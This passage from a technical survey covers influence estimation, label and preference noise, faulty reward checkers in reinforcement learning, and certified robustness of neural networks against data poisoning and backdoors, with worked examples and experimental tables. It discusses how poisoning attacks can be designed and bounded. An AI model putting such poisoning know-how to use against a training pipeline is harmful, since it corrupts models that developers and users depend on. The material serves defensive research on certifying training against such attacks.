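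*Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (Chen, Golubovic and colleagues, 2026) reduces this computation by measuring influence on weighted sums of predictions. Differentiation is linear, so a backward pass that starts from a weighted sum of several predictions' gradients returns the same weighted sum of their influence scores. The method makes a limited number of these passes, each paired with a forward pass, and uses the results to estimate the scores for every prediction. One version, MAGE, chooses the weights that best reconstruct the full table of scores. Another, SPELL, gives every prediction equal importance and better predicts the results of retraining.

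The saving costs a good deal of accuracy. These are the rank correlations for 500 predictions after removing 1 per cent of the data:

| Backward passes | ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10 | Fine-tuned 92-million-parameter language model |
|---|---|---|
| 50 (SPELL) | 0.34 | 0.39 |
| 100 (SPELL) | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| 500 (MAGIC) | 0.91 | 0.995 |

With 5 per cent of the data removed, the correlation between MAGIC's predictions and the actual results fell to 0.78 for the image classifier but stayed at 0.996 for the language model. How large a data change a linear prediction can accurately cover therefore depends heavily on the training run.

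### A distribution over trained models

An estimate made with the training randomness fixed applies to one model, but a developer who plans to retrain with a new seed needs to know what is likely to happen across runs. Mlodozeniec and colleagues therefore treat training as drawing a model at random from a distribution that depends on the data. Removing an example shifts this distribution, which may change the average prediction, the spread between runs, or both. In one of their regression examples, removing one data point changed the average prediction only modestly but made separate runs disagree much more. A method that compares only averages would have ranked a different point as the most influential.

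This view also explains why tests that remove one example can be misleading. Suppose a removal changes the average loss on a test example by 0.001, while the loss varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.05. It would take about 5,000 runs on each dataset to make the standard error of the comparison as small as the effect. A method could correctly predict the shift in the distribution, yet its predictions could correlate poorly with the losses of individual retrained models.

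Derivatives of individual runs can miss part of the shift in the average result. One example is the earlier objective with two valleys, (θ² − 1)² + hθ, with the starting point drawn uniformly between −1 and 1. Changing h from −0.001 to 0.001 moves the bottom of each valley by −0.00025, which the derivative of nearly every run predicts. It also moves the hilltop between the valleys by 0.0005, so about one run in 4,000 ends in the other valley, about 2 away. These rare switches change the average result by −0.0005, twice as much as the movement within the valleys.

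Lee and colleagues found that influence scores for individual blocks of text were specific to one run. The rank correlation of the scores between runs with different seeds, batch sizes or optimisers was at most 0.09. Patterns for kinds of data did carry over between runs. For instance, worked arithmetic examples and simple arithmetic facts were consistently over-represented among both the most helpful and the most harmful blocks.

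### Random removals and deliberate changes

Nearly all of these tests remove data at random, which is an easy case for a linear prediction because influence scores have different signs and most of the effects cancel. Suppose the scores of 50,000 examples follow a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ. Under the linear formula, removing a random 1 per cent changes the prediction by about 22σ, while removing the 500 examples with the highest scores changes it by about 1,330σ. A correlation of 0.96 on random subsets is therefore weak evidence of accuracy for a change sixty times larger.

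Another problem is that adding up individual influences can greatly underestimate the effect of removing a group of similar examples. Suppose 100 training examples contain the rare word in the earlier linear model, where w is the word's weight. With a weight-decay penalty λ and nλ = 1, the best weight is 100/101, or about 0.99. Removing one of these examples lowers w by only about 0.0001, because the other 99 still push w toward the same value. The 100 individual influences add up to a predicted fall of about 0.01, but removing all 100 examples reduces w to zero, a fall about a hundred times larger.

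Lee and colleagues' deletion experiment supports the same conclusion. The scores of the worked examples largely cancelled, averaging near zero. Yet when they removed all worked examples from eight further passes of training, the model solved none of 200 test problems, compared with 148 when they removed the same amount of data at random. The scores came from much shorter windows, so this doesn't directly test the linear prediction, but it shows that an average score can reveal little about a whole category of data.

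Higher derivatives can account for such interactions. Gunn (2026), in *How to sketch a learning algorithm*, points out that adding up individual influences may work for random deletions but fail for worst-case or closely related ones. Gunn's method estimates higher-order terms of the Taylor series by differentiating the training run in random directions. It can reach any chosen error for a small number of deletions, and the computation needed grows roughly as one over the error squared. The proof requires the terms of the series to shrink quickly, a condition that Gunn also calls stability. Gunn has tested this condition only on a very small language model. Lee and colleagues encountered enormous derivatives, which suggests that long training runs from scratch can violate it.

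An attacker can also add examples that resemble nothing in the original data. The derivative at weight zero predicts the effect of adding a small amount of such data, and researchers have used influence functions to design poisoning attacks. Retraining can confirm that an attack works, but failing to find one is only weak evidence that none exists, because a damaging change may lie where the linear prediction no longer holds.

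## Wrong labels and noisy rewards

Most errors in training data are accidents, such as an annotator clicking the wrong box or an automatic checker rejecting a correct answer because of its format. The bound 2Lε/μ covers such errors, but it allows for the worst case, in which they all push the parameters in the same direction. Random errors partly cancel, so they usually move the parameters less.

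### Label noise in least squares

Linear regression predicts each label yᵢ as xᵢ·θ and minimises F(θ) = (1/2n) Σ (xᵢ·θ − yᵢ)². Its Hessian, H = (1/n) Σ xᵢxᵢᵀ, does not depend on the labels, so the first-order shift formula is exact. Adding an error ξᵢ to each label moves the minimiser by

H⁻¹ (1/n) Σ ξᵢxᵢ

Suppose the errors are independent, with mean zero and standard deviation σ. Along a direction with curvature h, the sum (1/n) Σ ξᵢxᵢ has a standard deviation of σ√(h/n), because h is the mean square of the data's components in that direction. Dividing by h gives the typical movement:

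σ/√(nh)

With σ = 1 and 10,000 examples, random errors typically move the minimiser 0.01 along a direction with curvature 1 and 0.1 along one with curvature 0.01. A gradient gap of the same size in both directions would move it a hundred times farther in the flatter one. Random errors move it only ten times farther because the data vary little along that direction, so the errors change the gradient less there. Four times as much data would halve the movement from random errors in both directions.

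Wrong class labels do not have mean zero. Let the labels be +1 and −1, and let the two classes flip with probabilities ε₊ and ε₋. The average observed label for a true label y is then

(1 − ε₊ − ε₋)y + (ε₋ − ε₊)

Least-squares predictions are linear in the labels, so if the model includes a constant term, random label flips change its average prediction in the same way as they change the average label. With labels of +1 and −1, flipping 20 per cent of both classes turns the prediction f(x) into 0.6f(x). The parameters shrink by 40 per cent however much data there is, but every prediction keeps its sign and class. Flipping 20 per cent of only the positive labels turns f(x) into 0.8f(x) − 0.2. Inputs with f(x) between 0 and 0.25 are then wrongly classified as negative, and more data doesn't correct this.

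### Why early stopping protects large networks

A network with more parameters than examples can fit every wrong label. *Symmetrization of Loss Functions for Robust Training of Neural Networks* (2026) describes a 2017 experiment in which Zhang, Bengio, Hardt, Recht and Vinyals trained deep networks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet with random labels. The networks fitted the labels easily, which showed that they could memorise a whole dataset.

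Stopping early can prevent this. In the earlier example with curvatures of 1 and 0.01, 100 steps of gradient descent covered nearly all the distance to the minimum in the steep direction but only 9.5 per cent of it in the flat one. In least squares, stopping after those 100 steps reduces the typical movement due to noise in the flat direction from 0.1 to 0.0095. Any useful signal in that direction shrinks by the same factor, so early stopping helps only if the correct labels depend mainly on the steep directions.

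*Gradient Descent with Early Stopping is Provably Robust to Label Noise* (Li, Soltanolkotabi and Oymak, 2019) shows why this is often true of neural networks. In a group of ten nearly identical images, nine might be labelled 1 and one wrongly labelled −1. A change in the parameters moves all ten predictions together, so they quickly approach the average label, 0.8. This is closer to 1 than to −1, so the network classifies even the mislabelled image correctly. Gradient descent is slow to fit the wrong label because the network must separate its predictions for images that barely differ.

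Their theorem makes the following assumptions:

- The inputs have length 1 and form K clusters of similar size, each with radius r. All inputs in a cluster have the same true class, and clusters of different classes have centres at least 2r apart.
- Each class has a number between −1 and 1 as its label, and these numbers are at least s apart. In every cluster, at most a fraction s/8 of the labels are wrong.
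- The network has one hidden layer with a smooth activation function. Training starts from random Gaussian weights, uses full-batch gradient descent on the squared error, and changes only the incoming weights W.
- The hidden layer has at least of order K²‖C‖⁴/λ⁴ neurons, where C is the matrix of cluster centres and λ measures how easily the network can tell them apart. The radius r is at most of order sλ²/K².

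With a suitable step size, after a number of steps of order ‖C‖²/λ, the network very probably gives the true class for every input within r of a cluster centre. This includes the mislabelled training examples. Up to logarithmic factors, its distance from the starting weights W₀ after t steps is at most

A(√(K/λ) + K²rt/(λ‖C‖²))

where A depends only on the activation function. A run on the correct labels from the same start satisfies the same bound, so the two runs are at most twice this distance apart.

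A second theorem gives a lower bound on how far W must move from its random start for the network to fit a wrong label. If two inputs lie within r of each other and have labels at least s apart, fitting both exactly requires moving W a distance of at least order s/r. The bound is therefore larger for wrong labels in tighter clusters.

Li and colleagues also trained a four-layer network on handwritten digits after replacing half of the labels with random ones. With early stopping, the network gave the true label for nearly all the training images. After 200 passes through the data, it fitted the corrupted labels almost perfectly and did much worse on new images. In a smaller image classifier trained on two CIFAR-10 classes, they measured how strongly the predictions for 10,000 images responded to changes in the parameters. Only 10 to 20 directions produced a response more than a tenth as strong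 as the strongest, which is consistent with a few fast directions and many slow ones.

The protection depends on correct labels outnumbering wrong ones in every cluster. If an unusual example with no close neighbours is mislabelled, there are no correct labels nearby to offset the error. An attacker could also concentrate wrong labels in a single cluster so that they outnumber the correct ones.

### Two ways to correct the loss

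Changing the loss ℓ can also reduce the effect of wrong labels. For two classes, let z be the model's score for the observed label, positive if the model agrees with it. Flipping the label changes z to −z, so with a flip rate of ε the expected loss is (1 − ε)ℓ(z) + εℓ(−z).

A loss is symmetric if ℓ(z) + ℓ(−z) = c for some constant c. The expected loss then becomes

(1 − 2ε)ℓ(z) + εc

For ε below one half, this has the same minimiser as the clean loss, and we don't need to know ε. With k classes, the same result requires the losses for all k possible labels to add up to a constant. If errors are also spread evenly over the wrong classes, the minimiser stays the same for any error rate below (k − 1)/k, or 90 per cent for ten classes, according to *A Curriculum View of Robust Loss Functions* (2023).

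The standard logistic loss, log(1 + e^(−z)), is not symmetric, but the mean absolute error is. If the model gives the observed label probability p, this error is 2(1 − p), and its gradient with respect to the label's score is proportional to p(1 − p). The gradient nearly vanishes when p is close to zero, so labels to which the model assigns very low probability have little effect on training, including correct labels on difficult examples. *Robust Loss Functions under Label Noise for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) found that training with the mean absolute error was robust to label noise but slow.

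If we know the flip rate, we can instead correct any loss by reweighting:

ℓ̂(z) = ((1 − ε)ℓ(z) − εℓ(−z))/(1 − 2ε)

The ℓ(−z) terms cancel when the loss is averaged over the random flips, leaving ℓ(z). When the flip rates differ by class, the loss for an example with observed label y is ((1 − ε₋ᵧ)ℓ(z) − εᵧℓ(−z))/(1 − ε₊ − ε₋), where εᵧ is the flip rate of class y and ε₋ᵧ is that of the other class.

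At ε = 0.4, the observed label has a weight of 3 and the opposite label a weight of −2. These large opposing weights make the loss on any one dataset very noisy. With the logistic loss, ℓ̂ also falls without limit as z grows. A network that can fit each example separately can therefore keep lowering its training loss by memorising the observed labels, including the wrong ones.

### Flipped preferences in language models

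Developers often train language models on pairs of answers in which an annotator has picked the better one. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) applies the logistic loss to a score z for each pair. This score is proportional to the increase in the preferred answer's log-probability during training minus the increase in the rejected answer's. *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that real preference datasets usually contain 20 to 40 per cent noisy pairs.

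Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, apply the reweighting formula to DPO. For a simplified model whose scores are linear in its d parameters, and data that cover every direction, they bound the distance from the optimal parameters by a term of order

√(d/n)/(1 − 2ε)

With 40 per cent of the preferences flipped, the bound is five times as large as for clean data, and matching the clean-data bound takes 25 times as many comparisons. In an experiment at that flip rate, GPT-2 large was trained to write positive film reviews. After 1,000 steps, the average reward was 0.88 with ordinary DPO and 0.99 with the corrected loss, the same as with clean data.

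The corrected loss requires knowing the flip rate. In *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences*, Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues (2025) use symmetric losses instead, and prove that for preferences these also handle unequal flip rates. Swapping the order of two answers reverses both the label and the sign of the score, so only the overall flip rate matters. Suppose the first answer is better in 80 per cent of pairs, and an annotator wrongly picks it in half of the others. This affects the loss in the same way as flipping 10 per cent of all labels at random.

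The correction by Wang and colleagues needs only an upper limit on the flip rate. With a = ε/(1 − ε), their loss is

−log((eᶻ + a)/(eᶻ + 1))

This loss never exceeds −log a, and its gradient vanishes when the model strongly disagrees with a label. The proof assumes that one answer in each pair is better and that everyone would prefer it. If people really are split 70 to 30, setting ε to 0.3 trains the model as if they all agreed.

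How much flipped preferences matter depends on which ones flip. *Learning Where It Matters* (2026) reports how often Pythia-2.8B, trained with DPO on a dataset of helpful and harmless answers, ranked the preferred answer higher:

| Share of labels flipped | Random flips | Flips that depend on answer length |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 63.3% | 63.3% |
| 10% | 62.3% | 51.7% |
| 20% | 62.9% | 54.3% |
| 40% | 57.0% | 52.0% |

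Flipping 10 per cent of the labels according to length did more harm than flipping 40 per cent at random. An earlier study, *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (2024), found that three types of noise did similar harm at equal rates. Each additional 10 points of noise lowered the win rate by less than 10 points while noise was below 30 per cent, but could lower it by 20 to 30 points once noise exceeded 40 per cent. The two studies' results may differ because a model can learn a general preference for short or long answers from flips based on length, but cannot learn a rule from random flips.

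The effect of flipped labels also depends on how difficult the comparison is. In *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, Im and Li (2025) trained Llama-3.1-8B to recognise statements expressing particular attitudes. The model stayed accurate at higher flip rates when its internal representations of the two kinds of statement were far apart than when they were close together. For poorly separated data, their theory requires the number of examples to grow at least in proportion to 1/(1 − 2ε)², the same factor as in Ray Chowdhury and colleagues' bound. In *When Human Preferences Flip*, Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025) therefore estimate a separate flip probability for each comparison.

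### Faulty reward checkers

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model writes several answers to a question and a program checks each one. A common training method, GRPO, subtracts the answers' average reward from each answer's reward and divides by the standard deviation. Training then makes answers with above-average rewards more likely.

A checker can accept a wrong answer (a false positive) or reject a correct one (a false negative). If these errors are random, the average reward of a correct answer exceeds that of a wrong one by

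J = 1 − (false-positive rate) − (false-negative rate)

This is the factor 1 − ε₊ − ε₋ from the least-squares example. The constant that moved the class boundary there cancels here because GRPO subtracts the group average.

Checkers vary widely in accuracy. Gupta and Joshi (2026) survey 58 studies in *Checking the Checkers*. They report that, on one set of mathematics problems, a rule-based checker rejected 10.4 per cent of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones. A language model used as a checker rejected 16.2 per cent of correct answers and accepted 33.6 per cent of wrong ones. J, the share of correct answers accepted minus the share of wrong answers accepted, was therefore about 0.90 for the rules and 0.50 for the language model.

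Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, model GRPO mathematically and predict that J determines the direction of learning. A positive J leads to the same final accuracy as a perfect checker, only more slowly. At zero the model learns nothing, and below zero it gets worse. They tested this by training Qwen2.5-3B to write Python programs for 1,410 steps, starting from an accuracy of about 12.8 per cent:

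| J | False positives | False negatives | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |

The runs were too short to show whether noisy training eventually catches up. If developers add a penalty for departing from the original model, as many do, noisy training can't catch up even in theory, because it settles at an accuracy that depends on J.

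Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, found more tolerance of noise in Qwen3 8B, also on Python problems. They sometimes reversed the test results for all the answers in a group. At rates up to 20 per cent, the average score stayed within 1 point of the clean result of 89.0, although the confidence interval at 20 per cent extends to a loss of 2.9 points. Reversing the results for individual answers did more harm. At a rate of 10 per cent, the best score was 86.4, compared with 89.1 for whole groups and 90.0 without noise. One reason is that when all the answers in a group are equally good, reversing one result makes that answer look better or worse than the rest, while reversing every result creates no difference between them.

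Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, dispute earlier findings that models trained on wrong reference answers lose little accuracy. They found that at least 16 per cent of the supposedly wrong answers in that work were correct. When they removed these and trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on wrong answers only, its accuracy was 8.5 to 10 points lower than with correct answers, and no better than when they rewarded only the format. With 10 per cent wrong answers, accuracy was 1.5 points lower on average.

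Human errors had a similar effect. Zhu and Kang checked 600 database questions from a widely used training set and corrected 372 of them. Across five models, accuracy was 5.7 to 12.1 points lower after training on the original versions than after training on the corrected ones.

The two sets of experiments used different kinds of error. Plesner and colleagues drew new random errors each time a question came up, so the errors tended to cancel over training. A wrong reference answer rewards the same mistake every time. Zhu and Kang also took their wrong mathematics answers from the model itself, which already tended to produce them. A correction based on error rates did not help, even when they supplied the true rates, because it assumes that errors do not depend on the question.

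J does not fully predict the effect of random errors either. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which Qwen2.5-7B scored 72.0 per cent on a mathematics test after training with rewards reversed on 40 per cent of questions, compared with 75.9 per cent without noise. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with 30 per cent reversed, where J is 0.4. In another study, random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on the same test by 21.4 points, although J was zero. Other model families gained little or got worse, and the Qwen model could complete many of the test problems from their opening words, so its earlier training data probably included them. Apparent tolerance of noise on an old test may therefore reflect the model's earlier training.

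*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) found in controlled experiments that training can stall or collapse when errors depend on a feature of the answer that the model can learn to produce.

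## Computing every parameter value an attacker could reach

In data poisoning, an attacker deliberately alters the training data and, unlike accidental errors, the alterations can all push the parameters in the same direction. The bound 2Lε/μ covers data poisoning only when the loss is strongly convex. Abstract Gradient Training (AGT) makes no assumption about curvature. It follows one actual training run and computes an interval for each parameter that contains every value the parameter could have reached under any permitted change to the data. *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (Sosnin, Müller and colleagues, 2024) introduced the method, and *Abstract Gradient Training* (Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues, 2025) extended it to deleted examples and to tighter kinds of bound.

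The result is a certificate, a proof that no permitted change can move the outcome beyond a stated limit. The certificate applies to one starting point, one order of examples and one set of training settings, such as step size, as in the matched runs above. The attacker may know all of these but can change only the data.

### Bounded and unbounded attackers

A bounded attacker may alter up to n examples, changing each input by at most ε and each label by at most ν. Label flipping is the case where ε is zero and a label can change to any other class. An unbounded attacker may replace up to n examples with anything.

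AGT applies the limit n to each batch separately. Its certificates therefore also cover an attacker who alters n examples in the whole dataset, even if all of them fall in the same batch.

### The algorithm

At the start, each parameter's interval contains only its starting value. Every training step then updates the intervals as follows:

1. For each example in the batch, bound the model's outputs over all parameters in the current intervals.
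2. Work backwards through the network to bound the example's gradient, first with the example unchanged and then with the worst permitted alteration.
3. For each parameter, add up the upper bounds for the unchanged examples. Then add the n largest increases that altering an example could cause, and divide by the batch size. Do the same for the lower bounds.
4. Subtract α times the largest possible gradient from the lower end of the parameter's interval, and α times the smallest from the upper end.

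The first two steps use interval arithmetic. For example, if one number lies between 1 and 2 and another between −1 and 3, their product lies between −2 and 6. Sosnin and colleagues also adapted CROWN, an existing method that bounds a network's outputs by linear functions of its inputs. It gave narrower intervals than interval arithmetic for deep networks but sometimes wider ones for shallow networks with many neurons, so they ran both methods and kept the narrower result.

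Step 3 overestimates the attacker's power because it may use a different set of n examples for each parameter, while a real attacker has to choose one set for all of them.

### Two steps by hand

As an example, a model predicts θx with loss ½(θx − y)². The dataset has four points, all with x = y = 1, and every step uses all four. Training starts at θ = 0 with α = 0.1, and the attacker may change one label per batch by up to 1.

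1. At θ = 0, the gradient of each unchanged point is θ − 1 = −1. Changing one label by 1 changes the average of the four gradients by 0.25, so the average lies between −1.25 and −0.75. The interval after this step is [0.075, 0.125].
2. For θ in this interval, the gradient of an unchanged point lies between −0.925 and −0.875. Including the attack, the average lies between −1.175 and −0.625. The lower end moves to 0.075 + 0.0625 = 0.1375, and the upper end to 0.125 + 0.1175 = 0.2425.

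After two steps, an attacker can actually reach values from 0.1425 to 0.2375. AGT's interval is too wide by 0.005 at each end because the method treats the parameter and its gradient as independent. To find the upper end, it combines the largest parameter value, 0.125, with the most negative gradient, which occurs only at θ = 0.075, so no single run can have both.

This slack compounds because each step multiplies the width of the true range by 0.9 and the width of AGT's interval by 1.1, before the new attack adds 0.05 to each.

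| Steps | Width of the reachable range | Width of AGT's interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.050 | 0.050 |
| 2 | 0.095 | 0.105 |
| 10 | 0.33 | 0.80 |
| 50 | 0.50 | 58.2 |

Interval arithmetic thus loses the contraction that strong convexity provides, and the width grows by a factor of 1 + αβ per step, as in the growth recursion for non-convex losses. In this example, rewriting the update so that θ appears only once, as 0.9θ + 0.1 plus the attacker's contribution, would remove the excess width, but a neural network's update has no such simple form.

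### From a parameter interval to a limit on the attack

Let Θ be the set of all parameter vectors within the final intervals, and let M(D′) be the parameters that training returns on an altered dataset D′. For any measure J of the attacker's success,

max J(M(D′)) ≤ max J(θ)

where the left side covers every permitted dataset D′ and the right side every θ in Θ. The proof is short. The most successful attack produces some parameter vector, and that vector lies in Θ, so the maximum over Θ is at least as large.

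Suppose the attacker in the example wants a high loss on the point x = y = 1. Without an attack, two training steps give θ = 0.19 and a loss of 0.328. The highest loss in AGT's interval is 0.372, at θ = 0.1375, so no permitted attack can push the loss above that. The best permitted attack reaches 0.368.

For a classifier, AGT bounds the score of each class over all of Θ. If the lowest possible score of the predicted class is above the highest possible score of every other class, no permitted attack can change the prediction. Certified accuracy is the share of test examples that the model classifies correctly with this guarantee. A backdoor is behaviour that the model learns from poisoned data and shows only when the input contains a trigger. To rule one out, the calculation must also cover every input the trigger could produce.

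### Why unbounded attackers require clipping

An unbounded attacker could replace one label in the example with 1,000,001, which would move θ by 25,000 in a single step. A larger label would move it farther, so no finite interval contains every possible result.

AGT therefore limits every component of each example's gradient to between −κ and κ. The n replaced examples can contribute at most nκ to the sum in either direction. With κ = 1, the first step of the worked example gives the interval [0.05, 0.1]. Clipping also prevents the intervals from growing exponentially. No parameter can move more than ακ per step, so its interval after T steps is at most 2ακT wide. The certificate holds only if the developer trains with this clipping, so in this case AGT does not certify an unmodified training procedure.

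### Experiments on neural networks

Sosnin and colleagues trained a network with one hidden layer of 50 neurons, or about 650 parameters, to predict household electricity use from 11 measurements. One pass through two million records in batches of 10,000 took about 200 steps. The bounds on the test error stayed informative even when the attacker could alter every record by a limited amount.

The bounds loosened as training continued, and they loosened faster with a larger step size. They were also looser for wider and deeper networks. Larger batches tightened the bounds because a fixed number of poisoned examples makes up a smaller share of each batch. An attacker who can alter 100 examples per batch controls 1 per cent of a batch of 10,000 but all of a batch of 100.

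The width of the bounds also depends on the type of alteration. For a small classifier of points in the plane, allowing 5 flipped labels per batch gave bounds about as wide as allowing small changes to the inputs of 200 examples. A flip moves a label across its whole range, while ε keeps each input close to its original value.

For handwritten digits, the researchers reduced each image to 32 numbers and trained a linear classifier for only three steps, each using all 60,000 images. AGT had higher certified accuracy than an earlier method based on random noise when few labels were flipped, but never higher than a method that trains 3,000 models on separate parts of the data. AGT took seconds, while training the 3,000 models took about 20 hours. AGT has difficulty with problems that have many classes because its bound on each class probability combines the highest possible score of one class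 with the lowest possible scores of all the others. Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026) note in *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* that the resulting bounds can become useless within a few steps.

In the first of two further experiments, both on fine-tuning, Sosnin and colleagues pre-trained a network to tell normal retinal scans from abnormal ones, leaving out a rare condition. They then fine-tuned its dense layer on batches of 6,000 scans that included the condition. With up to about 600 wrong labels per batch, they could guarantee the fine-tuned model would be at least as accurate as the pre-trained one. When the attacker could alter the images instead, this guarantee failed at about 500 scans per batch with ε above 0.02. Guarantees against backdoors were much weaker. Even with clean training data, allowing a trigger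 to change each pixel by 0.009 reduced certified accuracy below 50 per cent.

The second fine-tuning experiment used a network that predicts steering angles from road images. The researchers fine-tuned its dense layers, which have 100, 50 and 10 neurons, on a video with difficult lighting. Fine-tuning reduced the error on that video. However, the guaranteed upper limit on the error rose with the number of labels the attacker could alter, and it rose much faster when the attacker could change each label by more.

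The researchers also attacked their own models. Randomly mislabelling retinal scans significantly reduced accuracy, though it stayed above the certified minimum. In the electricity network, attacks designed to shift particular parameters left them close to their clean values and well inside the intervals. These attacks were simple, so the gap could reflect weak attacks or loose bounds.

### Tighter bounds at a higher price

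Sosnin and colleagues measured the slack on a problem small enough to check every possible attack. They trained a linear classifier with 10 parameters on 128 points for 14 steps, and let the attacker flip one label. They then retrained once for each possible flip, which gave the true range of every parameter.

They then replaced interval arithmetic with mathematical optimisation. They wrote the training run as a set of equations and inequalities, then searched for the smallest and largest value of each parameter that satisfies them. Products of unknown quantities, such as a weight multiplied by a neuron's activation, make the problem quadratic. Yes-or-no choices, such as whether the attacker flips a particular label, require variables that can only be 0 or 1, which makes it a mixed-integer problem. Replacing the products with linear bounds, or letting the yes-or-no variables take any value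 between 0 and 1, simplifies the problem but widens the computed ranges.

This table gives the combined width of the 10 intervals, with computing time in brackets:

| Method | One step at a time | All 14 steps together |
|---|---|---|
| Interval arithmetic | 339.7 (2 seconds) | – |
| Linear | 311.3 (1 minute) | 207.7 (3 minutes) |
| Quadratic | 296.4 (1.2 hours) | 201.9 (9.2 hours) |
| Mixed-integer linear | 207.5 (6 minutes) | 16.6 (2.5 hours) |
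| Mixed-integer quadratic | 198.5 (5 minutes) | 15.3 (54 minutes) |

The mixed-integer quadratic problem for the full run is exact, and each limit it found can be reached with a single flip. More than 95 per cent of the width from interval arithmetic therefore covered values the attacker could not reach. Most of the improvement required both solving all the steps together and keeping the yes-or-no choices. Using linear bounds on the products loosened the result much less than giving up either of these.

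The exact method is hard to scale because it needs a copy of the network's parameters for every step and the gradient of every example in every batch. Splitting the run into windows of five steps did not help. With that split, the mixed-integer quadratic version took about 15 hours and gave a width of 52.2.

Even exact parameter intervals give somewhat loose bounds on the model's predictions. The intervals include combinations in which all the parameters take their extreme values at once, although different extremes may require different attacks.

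### Exact certificates for ordinary training

A certification method is sound if all its guarantees are true, and complete if it also finds every true guarantee. AGT with intervals is sound but not complete. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues, 2026) achieves both by putting the alteration of the data, the training run and the final test into a single optimisation problem. Any solution that satisfies the constraints is a working attack. As the solver searches, it also lowers a proven limit on how successful an attack could be. When the best attack found reaches that limit, no stronger attack exists and the limit is exact.

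The tests used linear models with 80 to 320 training examples and gave the solver one hour per problem. On 100 points in two interlocking crescents, the method found the provably worst attack only when fewer than six labels were flipped. Trying every five-label attack by retraining would take about 75 million runs. For six or more flips, the method still gave valid limits, though not necessarily the tightest ones. Earlier methods, including AGT with intervals, could not guarantee any accuracy above 0 per cent in any of these experiments, partly because each altered example has more influence in such small datasets.

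The worst attacks can also show how training fails. In a regression problem with data from 320 patients, the attacker could alter 50 labels by up to 0.5 and tried to maximise the loss throughout training. The optimal attack kept the model from converging by making the training loss oscillate.

### Exact certificates for very wide networks

Other researchers avoid following each training step by studying networks with infinitely wide layers. Training such a network is equivalent to fitting a simpler model whose predictions depend on the similarity between the test input and each training input. This similarity, called the neural tangent kernel, is the average dot product of the network's parameter gradients at the two inputs before training.

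*Provable Robustness of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks* (2024) uses this equivalence to certify node-classification networks against an attacker who can alter the nodes' features. *Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning* (2024) gives exact certificates against flipped labels, but the mixed-integer problem it solves is practical only for a few hundred training examples.

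Mohgaonkar and colleagues remove the need for this optimisation. They prove that with a strong enough penalty on large weights, every training example has equal weight in the simpler model, whatever its label. With labels yᵢ of 1 or −1 and similarities qᵢ to the test input, the prediction is then the sign of

Σ yᵢqᵢ

The attacker's best strategy is to flip the labels that contribute most to the current prediction. Suppose the contributions yᵢqᵢ are 3, 2, 2, 1 and −1, which add up to 7. Flipping the first label reduces the sum to 1, and also flipping the second reduces it to −3. One flip cannot change the sign but two can, so the prediction is certified against exactly one flip. Sorting the contributions takes little time even for large datasets.

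On CIFAR-10, Mohgaonkar and colleagues could guarantee some correct predictions after 1,000 flipped labels, or 2 per cent of the training set. The method based on training many separate models could not certify any test image beyond 500 flipped labels. However, the network they certified had one hidden layer with no nonlinear function, so it computed only a linear function of its inputs, which came from a separate image model trained without labels. The certificate assumes the inputs are clean, so it does not cover an attacker who alters the images.

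The guarantee is also only approximate for a real network. If the network's narrowest layer has w neurons, the network's outputs differ from those of the infinitely wide network by an amount of order ln(w)/√w, with high probability. Ignoring constants, this is about 0.2 for 1,000 neurons and 0.01 for a million. A difference of this size could change a prediction close to the boundary between classes.

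### The scale of current proofs

The main obstacle to certifying larger networks with intervals is the growth of the intervals, which is why most of the 2024 experiments used very large batches and few steps. The GPT-2 runs described earlier took 9,536 steps. If the intervals grew by only 1 per cent per step, a difference introduced at the start of such a run would grow by a factor of about 10⁴¹. Computing time is a smaller obstacle, as AGT took between 1.3 and 10 times as long per step as ordinary training in the 2024 experiments.

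In the experiment that came closest to a language model, Sosnin and colleagues classified film reviews. They used GPT-2 to turn each of 40,000 reviews into 768 numbers, then trained a small network with 100 hidden neurons on those numbers and certified only that network. GPT-2 stayed fixed, so the certificate depended on its parameters being trustworthy.

The most practical use of AGT today is certifying only a short final stage of training. It suits a developer who trusts the pre-trained model but not the new data, and who can fine-tune a few layers in large batches. It does not protect against poison already in the pre-training data.

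## Training methods that limit the influence of each example

Certificates for ordinary training quickly become loose, but developers can get stronger guarantees by changing the training procedure. They can add random noise that hides each example's effect, or train many models on separate data so that each example affects only one of them. These methods usually reduce accuracy, require more computation, or both.

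### Differential privacy

Researchers developed differential privacy to prevent published results from revealing whether a particular person's record was in the data. A randomised training procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for all datasets D and D′ that differ in one example and every set S of possible models,

P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε P(M(D′) ∈ S) + δ

Here ε and δ are privacy parameters, not the fraction of bad data and the stability bound they stood for earlier. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0, changing one example multiplies the probability of any outcome by at most 1.105. An outcome can be anything that depends on the trained model, such as the model misclassifying a certain image or containing a backdoor.

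Differential privacy is a form of stability. For losses between 0 and 1, it implies uniform stability of at most e^ε − 1 + δ. It compares the probabilities of outcomes rather than pairing individual runs, so it does not bound how far apart the parameters of two runs can be.

The standard private method for neural networks, DP-SGD, changes each step of SGD as follows:

1. Draw a batch by including each training example with the same small probability.
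2. Compute each example's gradient separately and clip it to a maximum length of C.
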